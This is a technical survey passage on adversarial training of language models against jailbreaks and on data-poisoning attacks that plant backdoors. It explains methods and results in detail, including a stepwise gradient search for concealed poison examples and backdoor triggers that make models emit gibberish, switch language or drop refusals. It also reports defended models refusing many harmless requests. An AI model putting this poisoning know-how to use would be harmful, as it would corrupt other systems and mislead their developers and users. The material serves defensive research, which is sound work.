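| Llama 2 7B | none | 43.2% | 97.5% | 42.5% | 10% | 0% |
| | CAT | 43.0% | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0% |

Two entries for Zephyr are uncertain. The published table labels the continuously trained model CAPO, but the text and training settings suggest it is CAT. The other uncertain entry is R2D2's PAIR figure, which the text gives as 40%.

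The gain in robustness comes from the noise, not the extra training. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran CAPO's training on Gemma without noise, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 percentage points. When they trained with noise computed in one gradient step per example instead of ten, it fell by 62.5 points.

They also found a correlation of 0.99 between Gemma models' loss under embedding attacks and their loss under GCG. They suggest using embedding attacks as a stand-in for GCG, which takes more compute, but the p-value they report implies that the correlation was calculated from about four models.

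The MMLU scores understate the drawbacks for users, because testers usually run MMLU without the special markers that surround a message in a chat. Xhonneux and colleagues put 5,700 MMLU questions to the models in chat format. The original Zephyr refused none, the continuously trained one refused 217, and the R2D2 model refused 308. Zephyr's score for conversation quality also fell from 7.28 to 5.51 out of 10 after continuous training.

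The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered the same request when it began with "Could you please". It had apparently learned to refuse requests phrased as commands, as most of the harmful requests in its training data were.

### Noise in hidden layers

Latent adversarial training adds the noise further inside the network. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) splits the model into an early part f, which turns text into internal vectors, and a later part g, which turns those vectors into an answer. Training minimises the loss on g(f(x) + δ), where δ is the noise. Because these vectors represent more abstract features than embeddings do, the researchers hoped that noise there would act on the cause of an unwanted behaviour instead of one wording of the request.

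Their noise is targeted, as in CAT. They applied it at four layers at once, with a separate limit for each layer, and only at the positions of the user's request. Training on untargeted noise, which only makes the safe answer less likely, worked about as well against some attacks and much worse against others.

On Llama 3 8B, Sheshadri and colleagues compared ordinary refusal training with refusal training plus noise in both the embeddings and the hidden layers. The noise reduced the success rate of the PAIR attack from 14.3% to 3.3% and that of the GCG attack from 3.9% to 0.9%. The success rate of an attack that writes the start of the model's reply fell from 13.5% to 6.8%. MMLU accuracy also fell, from 63.9% to 61.3%, and training took nine times as much computation. This comparison can't separate the effects of the two kinds of noise. On Llama 2, where they also tested embedding noise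 alone, combining the two gave the best average robustness. They caution that their automatic grader counted some failed attacks as successes.

Researchers have also used noise in hidden layers to remove backdoors without knowing the trigger. Noise is well suited to this because a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't include it in the training text.

### Almost no point in the ball is text

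The main objection to this method is that the noise doesn't resemble real attacks. *MixAT* (2025) points out that most perturbed embeddings correspond to no valid text. The noise is also so small that the only real text within its range is nearly always the original request. Xhonneux and colleagues set ε to a fraction of the average embedding length, 0.05 for Mistral and Llama 2. Two embeddings of length 1 with cosine similarity c lie √(2 − 2c) apart, so a second token fits inside a ball of radius 0.05 only if its similarity exceeds 0.998. The synonym threshold in HotFlip was 0.8, which allows a distance of 0.63. GCG also adds tokens to the request, which changes to the existing embeddings cannot do.

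Even so, CAT cut GCG's success rate on Mistral from 87.5% to 17.5%. Flatter slopes may explain part of this, because a model whose loss barely changes near the original embeddings may also respond less to larger changes. But flatter slopes could also make the gradient less useful for choosing GCG's shortlist, so some of the apparent robustness could come from a weaker search. Xhonneux and colleagues checked for the simplest version of this problem by removing the limit ε. Gradient attacks on the embeddings then succeeded against every model, so the gradients still carried useful information, but the check didn't test whether that information was enough for the harder search over tokens.

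### A theory of why the protection carries over

In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) offer a mathematical explanation for a much simpler model. They study in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. The prompt contains N pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where each yᵢ is the same unknown linear function of xᵢ, followed by a new x whose y the model must predict. The model is a linear transformer, which has attention but none of the usual nonlinear steps. It first multiplies every x by an embedding matrix W.

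During training, the adversary adds noise of length up to ε to each embedded example. At test time it instead changes the last M raw examples by up to ρ each, which stands in for an adversarial suffix. Fu and Wang prove an upper bound on the trained model's worst-case error at test time. Leaving out constant factors, it is:

(1 + Mρ²/N²) · (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + a constant

The numbers σ₁ to σ_d are the singular values of W, the factors by which it stretches its input in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. If these values are 2 and 1, the fraction is 17/(1 + ε⁴), which equals 17 without training noise, 8.5 when ε is 1, and 1 when ε is 2. Training with noise in the embeddings therefore lowers the bound on errors from changes to the raw input.

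The formula for the trained model also shows that, for a given W, the model's predictions shrink towards zero as ε grows, whatever examples the prompt contains. This is a drawback because a model that always predicts zero is perfectly stable but useless.

The theory is only suggestive as an answer to the objection. A lower upper bound on the error doesn't prove that the error itself is lower, and the proof covers a simplified training loss. More importantly, the theory's raw inputs are vectors of numbers that the attacker changes by small amounts. It has no equivalent of swapping one token for another, so it doesn't address the gap between the ball and real text.

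The bound also suggests a change to the training. If both singular values were 1.5 instead of 2 and 1, the fraction without noise would be 2 instead of 17. Fu and Wang therefore add a regulariser to CAT's loss, a penalty for uneven singular values, and call the result ER-CAT:

β · ∑ (σᵢ − σ̄)², where σ̄ is the average singular value

The penalty is 0.5β when the values are 2 and 1, and zero when both are 1.5. The table shows two of the six attacks, tested on 100 harmful requests with five attempts each. Utility is the share of comparisons, adjusted for length, in which a judge model preferred the tested model's answer to an older reference model's. Each cell gives results for the original model, CAT and ER-CAT, in that order.

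| Model | GCG success | PAIR success | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6 / 12.6 / 16.4% | 64.4 / 7.8 / 16.0% | 76.9 / 36.7 / 65.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6 / 7.4 / 7.6% | 56.0 / 12.2 / 16.2% | 91.0 / 15.8 / 29.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0 / 23.6 / 15.6% | 24.2 / 13.4 / 4.6% | 86.7 / 67.5 / 65.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2 / 3.4 / 2.4% | 41.8 / 5.0 / 3.8% | 86.0 / 45.7 / 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2 / 20.6 / 16.8% | 46.2 / 15.2 / 13.6% | 91.1 / 77.1 / 74.1% |
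| Gemma 2B | 41.8 / 18.0 / 16.0% | 21.0 / 4.4 / 3.6% | 64.0 / 41.8 / 40.4% |

CAT costs far more usefulness by this measure than by MMLU. Mistral's utility fell from 91.0% to 15.8%.

Fu and Wang conclude that ER-CAT balances robustness and utility better. It recovered about 70% of the utility lost under CAT on Vicuna but less than a fifth on Mistral, and more PAIR attacks succeeded on both. On Llama 2 and Qwen it improved robustness but slightly reduced utility. On Llama 3.1 it lost another 16 points of utility for almost no gain on these two attacks. Besides adding the regulariser, ER-CAT gives the adversarial loss a weight of 0.1, where CAT gives it 0.5. The lower weight alone could account for the higher utility on Vicuna. Varying β between 0.2 and 1.0 made little consistent difference, which is another reason to doubt that the regulariser is responsible.

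### Putting the noise around real attacks

If the ball is too far from real attacks, a developer can move it. *MixAT* starts from rewritten versions of a harmful request and adds the noise to those, so that the perturbation set becomes:

S = {x′ + δ : x′ is a rephrasing of x, and ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε}

Half of the training batches use rephrased requests and half use the originals, all with embedding noise. To compare methods, the researchers tried 40 HarmBench requests directly and with six kinds of attack, and counted a request as broken if any of these attempts succeeded. The table gives the share of requests broken for models the researchers trained themselves.

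| Model | No defence | CAT | Rephrasings without noise | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 100% | 67.5% | 77.5% | 15% |
| Llama 3 8B | 90% | 82.5% | 70% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100% | 92.5% | 85% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100% | 82.5% | 100% | 7.5% |

CAT looks much weaker here than in its original tests, mainly because this set contains more attacks that rewrite the request. Against Zephyr trained with CAT, GCG succeeded 12.5% of the time and PAIR 55%. Training on rephrasings without noise reduced the success rate of the rephrasing attack used in training to 2.5% but left GCG at 55%. The objection is therefore largely right about rewritten requests but less so about token strings, against which the noise gives some protection.

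Training Zephyr with MixAT cost about $11, compared with $20 for CAT and an estimated $192 for R2D2. Adding a few GCG strings to the training halved the share of harmful requests on which an attack succeeded, to 7.5%, but raised the cost to $80. All these models refuse too many harmless requests. The undefended models answered at least 98% of 250 harmless requests that superficially resemble harmful ones. After MixAT training, Zephyr answered 74% and the other three models answered between 40% and 47%.

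### Giving hard examples more weight

CAT, CAPO and MixAT all minimise an average over training examples. A few requests on which the model still fails badly hardly affect the average, although an attacker would look for exactly those. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, address this with a method called WARDEN. It leaves the noise as it is and changes the weights of the examples:

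min over θ of max over q of ∑ qᵢLᵢ, subject to KL(q ‖ uniform) ≤ r

Here Lᵢ is the loss on example i under its worst-case noise, and the weights qᵢ sum to 1. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the weights are from uniform, and r is its upper limit. The method therefore searches for the worst weighting near the uniform one, much as the inner step searches for the worst noise near an embedding.

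Suppose a batch has two examples with losses of 1 and 3. With equal weights, the average loss is 2. With r = 0.1, the worst allowed weights are about 0.28 and 0.72, and the weighted loss is 2.44. The higher-loss example now has more than twice as much influence on the update as the other.

The worst weights can be found without a search because they are proportional to exp(Lᵢ/τ), where a small τ concentrates them on the hardest examples and a large τ keeps them nearly equal. WARDEN either learns τ along with the model or solves for it at every step, and it adds a small penalty on the divergence for numerical stability. Keeping the underlying parameter fixed did badly. In one setting on Mistral, it left an average attack success rate of 53.6%, worse than CAPO's 44.1% without reweighting.

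The next table gives average success rates over direct requests, human-written attacks, AutoDAN and GCG, again on 40 HarmBench requests.

| Model and base method | Version of WARDEN | Attack success: before / after | Harmless requests answered: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, CAPO | solved | 22.6 / 12.1% | 97.5 / 47.5% |
| Zephyr 7B, CAT | learned | 7.5 / 3.9% | 90 / 100% |
| Mistral 7B, CAPO | solved | 44.1 / 20.6% | 97.5 / 95% |
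| Mistral 7B, CAT | learned | 10.0 / 5.6% | 100 / 95% |
| Llama 2 7B, CAT | solved | 10.6 / 6.5% | 97.5 / 97.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, CAT | learned | 6.3 / 0% | 100 / 65% |
| Llama 3 8B, CAT | solved | 6.3 / 4.5% | 100 / 100% |
| Llama 3 8B, MixAT | learned | 3.1 / 1.3% | 90 / 100% |

Reweighting reduced the attack success rate in every row, but in two rows the model began to refuse a large share of harmless requests. Zephyr with CAPO refused more than half of them, so some of the added robustness may be a greater tendency to refuse.

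The tests also leave out PAIR and the other attacks in which a language model rewrites the request, and CAT gave the least protection against those attacks in the MixAT experiments. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that emphasising the hard examples in the training data does not guarantee robustness to substantially different attacks.

### Attacks designed for the defence

Nearly all the success rates above come from existing attack programs that nobody had adapted to the training method under test. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used strong adaptive attacks against 12 published defences and broke all of them. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the majority were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero.

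The success rate of a fixed set of attacks is only a lower limit on what an attacker can achieve, and a determined one may do far better. Small samples add uncertainty. If an attack fails on all 40 requests, its true success rate on similar requests could still be as high as 7%. That margin covers only the choice of requests, and testing more of them would not show how well a different attack would work. Sheshadri and colleagues' automated attacks rarely got past their Llama 3 model, but they found some prompts by hand that did.

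## Computing poisoned training examples with gradients

An outsider who can add or edit training examples can make the finished model fail in a chosen way. The mathematics is similar to what developers use when they train on worst-case noise to make a model more robust. Here the perturbation set S consists of changes to the training data, and the input that later triggers the failure may be completely ordinary.

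### The two-level objective

Let D be the clean training data and P the poisoned examples. The attacker's problem is:

min over P ∈ S of L_adv(θ*(P)), where θ*(P) is the θ that minimises L_train(D ∪ P, θ)

L_train is the developer's ordinary training loss on the combined data. L_adv measures how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants. For example, L_adv might be the loss on the label "positive" for hostile reviews of one film, and S might contain every set of 50 short reviews. The attacker chooses only P, and the developer unknowingly solves the inner problem by training the model.

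In adversarial training, the inner search for noise takes a few passes through a model whose parameters stay fixed. In poisoning, the inner problem is an entire training run, which must be repeated for every change to P. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) needed 8 hours of processor time to train a language model with 135 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A standard GCG search tests 256,000 candidate strings. Testing that many candidates for P at 8 hours each would take one processor more than 230 years. Rando and colleagues list compute-intensive training runs among the reasons why poisoning is harder to study in large language models than in classifiers.

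### A case that can be solved by hand

Suppose a learner estimates the mean of 1,000 points, and an attacker may shift 100 of them by at most 0.5 each to raise the estimate. The learner trains by finding the θ that minimises half the average squared distance to the points. This θ is the average of the points, so the attacker can calculate the effect of any change without retraining. Raising one point by 0.5 raises the estimate by 0.5/1,000 = 0.0005.

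If the attacker raises all 100 points by 0.5, the estimate rises by 0.05. If a coin toss decides the direction of each shift, most of the shifts cancel. The estimate then typically moves by 0.5 × √100/1,000 = 0.005, a tenth as much, although each point has moved just as far.

More data widens the gap between the effects of coordinated and random shifts. If the points have a standard deviation of 1, an estimate from 1,000 points has a sampling error of about 0.03, so the coordinated shift of 0.05 is only slightly larger. With 100,000 points, of which the attacker shifts 10,000, the coordinated shift is still 0.05, but the sampling error falls to 0.003 and the movement from random shifts to 0.0005.

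The result depends on the limit of 0.5. Without it, the attacker could move a single point by 1,000 and raise the estimate by 1. Statisticians have long studied data in which a small fraction of the points can take any value, a setting known as Huber contamination.

### Three ways to avoid retraining

A neural network has no formula for θ*(P), so attackers approximate it. One approach, unrolling, replaces the whole training run with a few steps of it. With a single step of size η, it uses:

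θ′ = θ − η∇L_train(D ∪ P, θ)

The attacker's loss at θ′ is an explicit function of P, so backpropagation can compute its gradient with respect to every number in the poisoned examples. For the mean, one step with η = 0.1 captures a tenth of each point's true effect, and ten steps capture about 65%. Even one step gives the correct direction in which to move each point.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) computed gradients through the entire training run in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*. Doing this by direct backpropagation requires storing every intermediate result, which takes terabytes even for a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Their algorithm instead saves a few checkpoints and reruns parts of the training to recover the states in between. For 1,000 steps, it might store about 30 states and use as much computation as four training runs.

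The gradients computed for standard training methods were often infinite or useless, so Engstrom and colleagues modified the network so that the outcome of training changed more smoothly with the data. They then altered 1,000 of 40,000 training images, requiring only that each remain a valid image. Accuracy on small colour photographs fell from 92% to 78%, while the best earlier attack had lowered it by less than one point under the same constraint. The same poisoned images reduced the accuracy of an unmodified training method from 92.8% to 82.6%.

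Influence functions take a different route. They start from a fully trained model and estimate how its parameters would have differed if one training example had been slightly different. Researchers developed them to explain predictions. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) describes their common goal as forecasting how a prediction changes when a training example gets more or less weight. For a change δ to an example z, one of n in the training data, the estimate is:

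Δθ ≈ −(1/n) · H⁻¹ · [∇_z∇_θ L(z, θ)] · δ

The term in square brackets measures how the gradient of the example's loss with respect to the parameters changes when the example changes. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describe how sharply the loss curves. The formula multiplies by the inverse of H because the parameters move less in directions where the loss curves sharply. For the mean, the bracket is −1 and H is 1, so Δθ = δ/1,000, which is exact. The attacker then multiplies Δθ by the gradient of L_adv to predict the change in L_adv.

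For a neural network, the formula is only an approximation, and the Hessian H is far too large to compute, with 64 trillion entries for a model with 8 million parameters. *Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) used a compressed version of H to choose 100 of 45,000 training images and compute small changes to them. Each attack aimed to make the retrained classifier give one test image a chosen label. The probability of that label rose in all 2,000 attempts, and the share of target images that received it rose from 10% to 37%. In a comparison on 50 attempts, the computed changes moved the classifier much further than random noise of the same size.

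Rosser and colleagues got much weaker results on text. They trained an 8-million-parameter language model on simple stories and tried to make it predict one animal where it would normally predict another, such as "cat" instead of "bee". They changed about 19 tokens in each of 100 documents and repeated the last part of the training. The chosen animal became more likely, but the model's top prediction changed at only about 0.1% of the relevant positions. They see no good evidence that such attacks would survive a full training run.

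Gradient matching avoids the Hessian altogether. The attacker computes the gradient of L_adv, which shows how the parameters would have to move, and searches for examples whose ordinary training gradient points the same way:

max over P ∈ S of cos(∇_θ L_adv(θ), ∇_θ L_train(P, θ))

A training step on P changes the parameters by −η∇L_train(P), so it changes the attacker's loss by about −η times the dot product of the training gradient and the gradient of the attacker's loss. Suppose the model has two parameters and the gradient of the attacker's loss is (3, 4). A candidate with the training gradient (4, 3) gives a dot product of 24 and a cosine of 0.96, so one step with η = 0.01 lowers the attacker's loss by about 0.24. A candidate with the training gradient (4, −3) gives a cosine of zero, so training on it barely changes the attacker's loss, although its gradient is just as long.

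Single-step unrolling maximises nearly the same dot product. Both methods estimate the effect of a poisoned example at one setting of the parameters. Training passes through many settings, so an example computed at one of them may not work at the others.

### Concealing the target phrase

Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) applied single-step unrolling to text in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*. The attacker chooses a phrase and wants the poisoned model to produce a particular kind of output whenever an input contains it. Unlike the universal triggers from Wallace's earlier work, the phrase can be a film title or a product name, so ordinary users set off the error by mentioning the film or product.

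The simplest method needs no gradients. The attacker writes negative sentences about the film, labels them positive and adds them to the training data. But a developer who notices the error can find these examples by searching for the title. Wallace and colleagues therefore required that the poisoned examples share no token with the phrase. Their search runs as follows:

1. Write a set of sentences that contain the phrase, each with the wrong label that the model should learn to give. For the film title, these were 50 negative sentences labelled positive. L_adv is the average loss on them.
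2. Copy one of these sentences as the first draft of a poisoned example.
3. Simulate one training step that includes the draft, and compute the gradient of L_adv with respect to each token embedding in the draft.
4. Rank replacement tokens by the dot product of their embeddings with this gradient, much as HotFlip does. Test the 50 most promising at the chosen position and keep the one that gives the lowest L_adv.
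5. Repeat until none of the phrase's tokens remain.

The attacker doesn't know the parameters of the developer's model or which other examples will share a batch with the poisoned one. The attacker therefore averages the gradient over many random batches and several clean models, which are trained from different random starting points and stopped at different times. Wallace and colleagues tested the finished examples on newly trained models.

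| Task | Phrase and intended error | Clean training examples | Poisoned examples | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment classification | "James Bond: No Time to Die" makes negative reviews positive | 67,439 | 50 | 49% |
| Text generation | "Apple iPhone" leads to negative text | about 50,000 | 150 | nearly 20% |
| German–English translation | "iced coffee" becomes "hot coffee" | 160,239 | up to 150 | over 40% |

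The sentiment classifier's accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by at most 0.1 percentage points, from 94.8% to 94.7%, so a standard test would not have revealed the attack. The translation test used only 36 sentences and relaxed the rule against shared tokens by allowing the word "coffee" in the poisoned examples. In that test, the attack had its highest success rate when it repeated examples in the data.

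Concealment makes the attack less effective. Fifty poisoned reviews that kept the film title changed the label every time, about twice as often as those without it. In translation, just over 30 examples containing the phrase were enough for a 100% success rate. The attack therefore works without gradients, and the gradient search is used to conceal it. A comparison with poisoned examples that have random words in place of the phrase would show how much the choice of words matters.

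The examples are also concealed only from a search for the phrase. In one poisoned review, a few disconnected words replace the title, but the sentence still ends with "a big fat waste of time" and is labeled positive. A reader would suspect an error. The examples for text generation are harder to spot because they have no labels and the gradient search often produced fluent sentences, such as a complaint about phones from a "Microsoft iPad". The model tends to treat similar product names alike, which may explain part of this result.

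### Defences and what they cost

Wallace and colleagues tried three defences on the sentiment classifier. The simplest is to stop training early, since accuracy on ordinary reviews rises quickly and then levels off, while the attack's success rate rises more slowly. Stopping early requires no knowledge of the attack, but it reduces accuracy somewhat. A developer who is unaware of the attack also can't measure its success, and so can't tell when to stop. The published curve is for poisoned examples that contain the title, so it is less certain that the concealed ones also take effect slowly.

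Another defence uses a small language model to rank the training examples by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model. Someone then inspects the most improbable examples and removes the poisoned ones. A search of the top 622 examples, about 9% of the set, found only 18 of the 50 poisoned ones. That is about four times as many as random inspection would find. The poisoned examples are hard to isolate this way because real film reviews also contain many odd sentences.

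A developer who has discovered the phrase can do better by ranking the training examples by how close their representations in the model are to those of the misclassified reviews containing it. Inspecting the first 1,555 examples in this ranking, or 22% of the set, was enough to find 42 of the 50 poisoned ones. Finding the hardest ones required inspecting up to half of the data. One person could do that in a few days for a collection of 7,000 short texts, but nobody could read half of a pretraining corpus.

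### Teaching a sequence that the data does not contain

The poisoned examples for "Apple iPhone" still contain the kind of text that the attacker wants, but about something else. Bouaziz and colleagues removed even that similarity. They wanted a language model to learn a secret prompt and a secret response, both made of random tokens, without the sequence appearing anywhere in the training data. They call this indirect data poisoning.

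They used gradient matching. If x is the secret prompt, y the secret response and p the text of a poisoned document, the search maximises:

cos(∇_θ[−log P(y | x)], ∇_θ[−log P(p)])

Following the gradient on the left would teach the model the secret directly, while the gradient on the right comes from ordinary training on the document. Bouaziz and colleagues searched over tokens by adapting the continuous relaxation that Guo and colleagues had used to attack text classifiers, making the directions of the two gradients match as closely as possible. They then scattered copies of the resulting documents through the corpus.

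The gradients came from a finished model, but the test used new models, trained from scratch on the poisoned corpus with different random initial parameters. These models had 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and trained on 5 or 10 billion tokens. Poisoned text made up less than 0.005% of the data. In one experiment with the 360-million-parameter model, the share was 0.003%, or 150,000 of 5 billion tokens, about the length of a novel. In another experiment, 0.001% was enough. Such percentages may not carry over to larger corpora, since *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) argues that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share.

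The full secret sequence never appears in the data, but parts of it do. The poisoned sample that Bouaziz and colleagues print repeats several words from the secret sequence, such as "fulfil" and "Walter". They therefore tested whether the model could learn the secret just from its tokens appearing together. As a baseline, they inserted pairs of tokens, one from the prompt and one from the response, into random text at the right distance apart. This worked far less well, so the model must learn more than pairwise associations from the optimised documents.

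### Testing for the secret

*Winter Soldier* is mainly meant to protect published datasets by helping their owners detect whether a company has trained a model on them. An owner can add poisoned documents before publishing the dataset, then later give the company's model the secret prompt and check whether the secret response is among its most likely continuations.

At each step of the response, the test counts a hit if the secret token is among the ℓ tokens that the model ranks as most likely. Because the owner drew the response at random from a vocabulary of V tokens, a model that has never seen the dataset scores a hit on a given token with probability ℓ/V, or about 0.04% with ℓ = 20 and V = 49,136. Its number of hits follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses, so the owner can calculate the exact probability of getting a given result by chance.

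Suppose there are four secrets, each with a five-token response, and three of the 20 response tokens appear in the model's lists. The probability of at least three appearing by chance is about 1 in 13 million. The calculation requires no assumptions about how the model works, because all the randomness comes from the owner's choice of tokens.

With four secrets that each had a one-token response, the test on the 360-million-parameter model gave a p-value (the probability of coincidence) of about 10^−14, roughly what would result if all four tokens appeared among the model's 20 most likely tokens. The baseline with paired tokens reached 10^−4 at best. For the largest model and 20 secret tokens, the p-value was about 10^−55, which requires most of the secret tokens to appear in the top 20. The next best method reached 4 × 10^−15 and needs all of the model's output probabilities, which companies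 rarely disclose. This test needs only the 20 most likely tokens, which some commercial services show.

A tiny p-value rules out coincidence but doesn't show how the documents got into the training data. The company may have trained on a copy that someone else had posted. The p-value also doesn't measure how firmly the model learned the secret, since a token counts as a hit even if the model ranks it twentieth.

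The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks. Poisoned documents also worked on models of other sizes. For a test on the smallest model, Bouaziz and colleagues computed documents with each of the three models:

| Model used to compute the documents | p-value on the 135-million-parameter model |
|---|---|
| 135 million parameters | 8 × 10^−4 |
| 360 million parameters | 2 × 10^−7 |
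| 1.4 billion parameters | 3 × 10^−11 |

An owner with a larger model can therefore protect data better, and an attacker with a larger model could poison it more effectively. Both have to know the target model's tokenizer. Bouaziz and colleagues did not test whether the documents work with a different tokenizer, or whether the secret survives the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

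The documents are easy to remove because they read as jumbled words, and a standard text-quality classifier rated them all as low quality. Many developers filter web text with such classifiers before training, which would remove the owner's protection along with any attack. Inserting the secret sequence directly teaches it to the model more reliably than the optimised documents do, but a company can prevent its model from repeating training data word for word. The owner also has to add the documents before releasing the dataset, so the method cannot protect data that is already public.

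## How many poisoned documents a pretraining corpus needs

Bouaziz and colleagues gave the size of their attack as a share of the training data, but an attacker has to write individual documents and get each one into the corpus. Whether larger models are harder to poison depends on whether a successful attack needs a fixed share of the corpus, which means more documents as corpora grow, or a fixed number of documents regardless of corpus size.

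### Two ways to limit the attacker

With D for the clean data and P for the poisoned documents, the two limits on the attacker are:

share budget: |P| ≤ α · |D ∪ P|

count budget: |P| ≤ k

Here |·| is the size of a set, α is a fixed fraction and k is a fixed number of documents. The two budgets diverge because developers train larger models on more text. A common rule is 20 tokens per parameter, called Chinchilla-optimal after a 2022 model whose developers studied how best to use a given amount of computation. The table compares the budgets for documents of 1,680 tokens. The last row is a hypothetical corpus.

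| Corpus in tokens | Documents needed for a 0.1% share | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 3,600 | 0.007% |
| 12 billion | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion | 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| 10 trillion | 6 million | 0.000004% |

Earlier studies of pretraining poisoning assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1%. If attacks needed that share, corpus size alone would protect the largest models, because few attackers could place six million poisoned documents in a corpus of six billion. But a larger corpus would give no protection if 250 documents were enough at any size, and it would offer the attacker more places to plant poisoned documents.

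### The 250-document experiment

Souly, Rando and colleagues compared the two budgets in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which gave eight combinations of model and corpus, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions and ran each of the 24 settings with three random seeds, for a total of 72 training runs.

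The backdoor made the model write gibberish after a trigger and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it in a model that has had no training beyond pretraining. Their measure was perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · ∑ log pᵢ), summed over the T tokens of the text

If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the average loss is 1.54 and the perplexity is 4.6. A model that assigns equal probability to 100 tokens at every step has a perplexity of 100. Gibberish has a high perplexity because nothing in the text makes the next token predictable.

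Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, by which point the text had visibly broken down. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500 the increase exceeded 200 in every setting by the end of training.

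The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% of the 260 billion used for the largest. The share fell more than twentyfold without weakening the attack. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in all the models. Because the poisoned documents were spread evenly, models at the same stage had seen about the same number of them but very different amounts of clean text.

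In the experiment, this backdoor required between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, at least in models of up to 13 billion parameters. The number stayed constant across a roughly fortyfold range of corpus sizes, but a 10-trillion-token corpus is far outside that range.

### Why more clean text does not dilute the backdoor

A simple counting model shows why the share of poisoned documents might not matter. Suppose a model recorded only how often gibberish follows a given phrase. If the trigger occurs 250 times in the corpus, always before gibberish, the model predicts gibberish after the trigger with certainty. Adding 100 billion tokens without the trigger would not change that prediction. In a neural network, however, all training examples adjust the same parameters, so clean text can weaken what the model learned from the poison. Souly and colleagues suggest that this is offset in larger models,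 which see more clean text but also need fewer examples to learn.

They checked the result with a different backdoor, which switches the model's output from English to German. To save computation, they started from a half-trained version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its training on mixtures in which 0.1% to 5% of the examples were poisoned. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on.

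The number of training steps that include poison also seems to matter. Models needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell into the same batch, the group of examples used for one parameter update. In another test, where every example in a batch was poisoned, a strong backdoor took about four batches, or some 4,000 examples. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the behaviour. When 250 documents are scattered over a huge corpus, nearly every one is the only poisoned document in its batch, which is the most efficient arrangement for the attacker.

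The number of poisoned examples needed also stayed roughly constant in fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining. Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo the switch to German, with datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. For all three sizes, it took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to push the success rate above 80%. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B to drop its refusals when a trigger was present, and a hundredfold increase in clean data again made little difference.

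To summarise the GPT-3.5 results, they had a program search for a formula that fits them. With β poisoned examples in a dataset of n, it found:

success rate ≈ (2/n)^(c^β), with c about 0.9

Under this formula, the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate grows very slowly, roughly as log log n. Increasing n from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number needed for 80% success by about a sixth. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit equally well. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data can strengthen its effect.

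The required number still depends on how the developer trains the model. The learning rate sets the size of each update. With 1,000 examples, lowering it to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. A hundredfold increase in clean data had a much smaller effect.

### What later training removes

A pretrained model is trained further before release, so a backdoor is useful to an attacker only if it survives that training. Souly and colleagues did not put their 72 models through this stage, but they tested the German backdoor in several ways.

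The backdoors' success rate in Pythia fell slowly over at least 1,700 further steps of training on clean text alone. The speed of the decline varied with how the poison had been mixed in, even though all the backdoors had worked almost perfectly at the start. The researchers compared only three mixtures, so they drew no conclusion about the cause. Clean data had more effect in fine-tuning. When the poisoned examples came at the beginning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the success rate of the Llama backdoor close to zero.

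They also imitated safety training. German output stood in for harmful output, and the training examples were German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 to below 30%, and 2,000 brought it close to zero on Pythia. This training did not require knowledge of the trigger, but it did directly target the unwanted behaviour. A developer may not think to do that for a behaviour that ordinary safety training does not cover.

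### Backdoors that make an agent act

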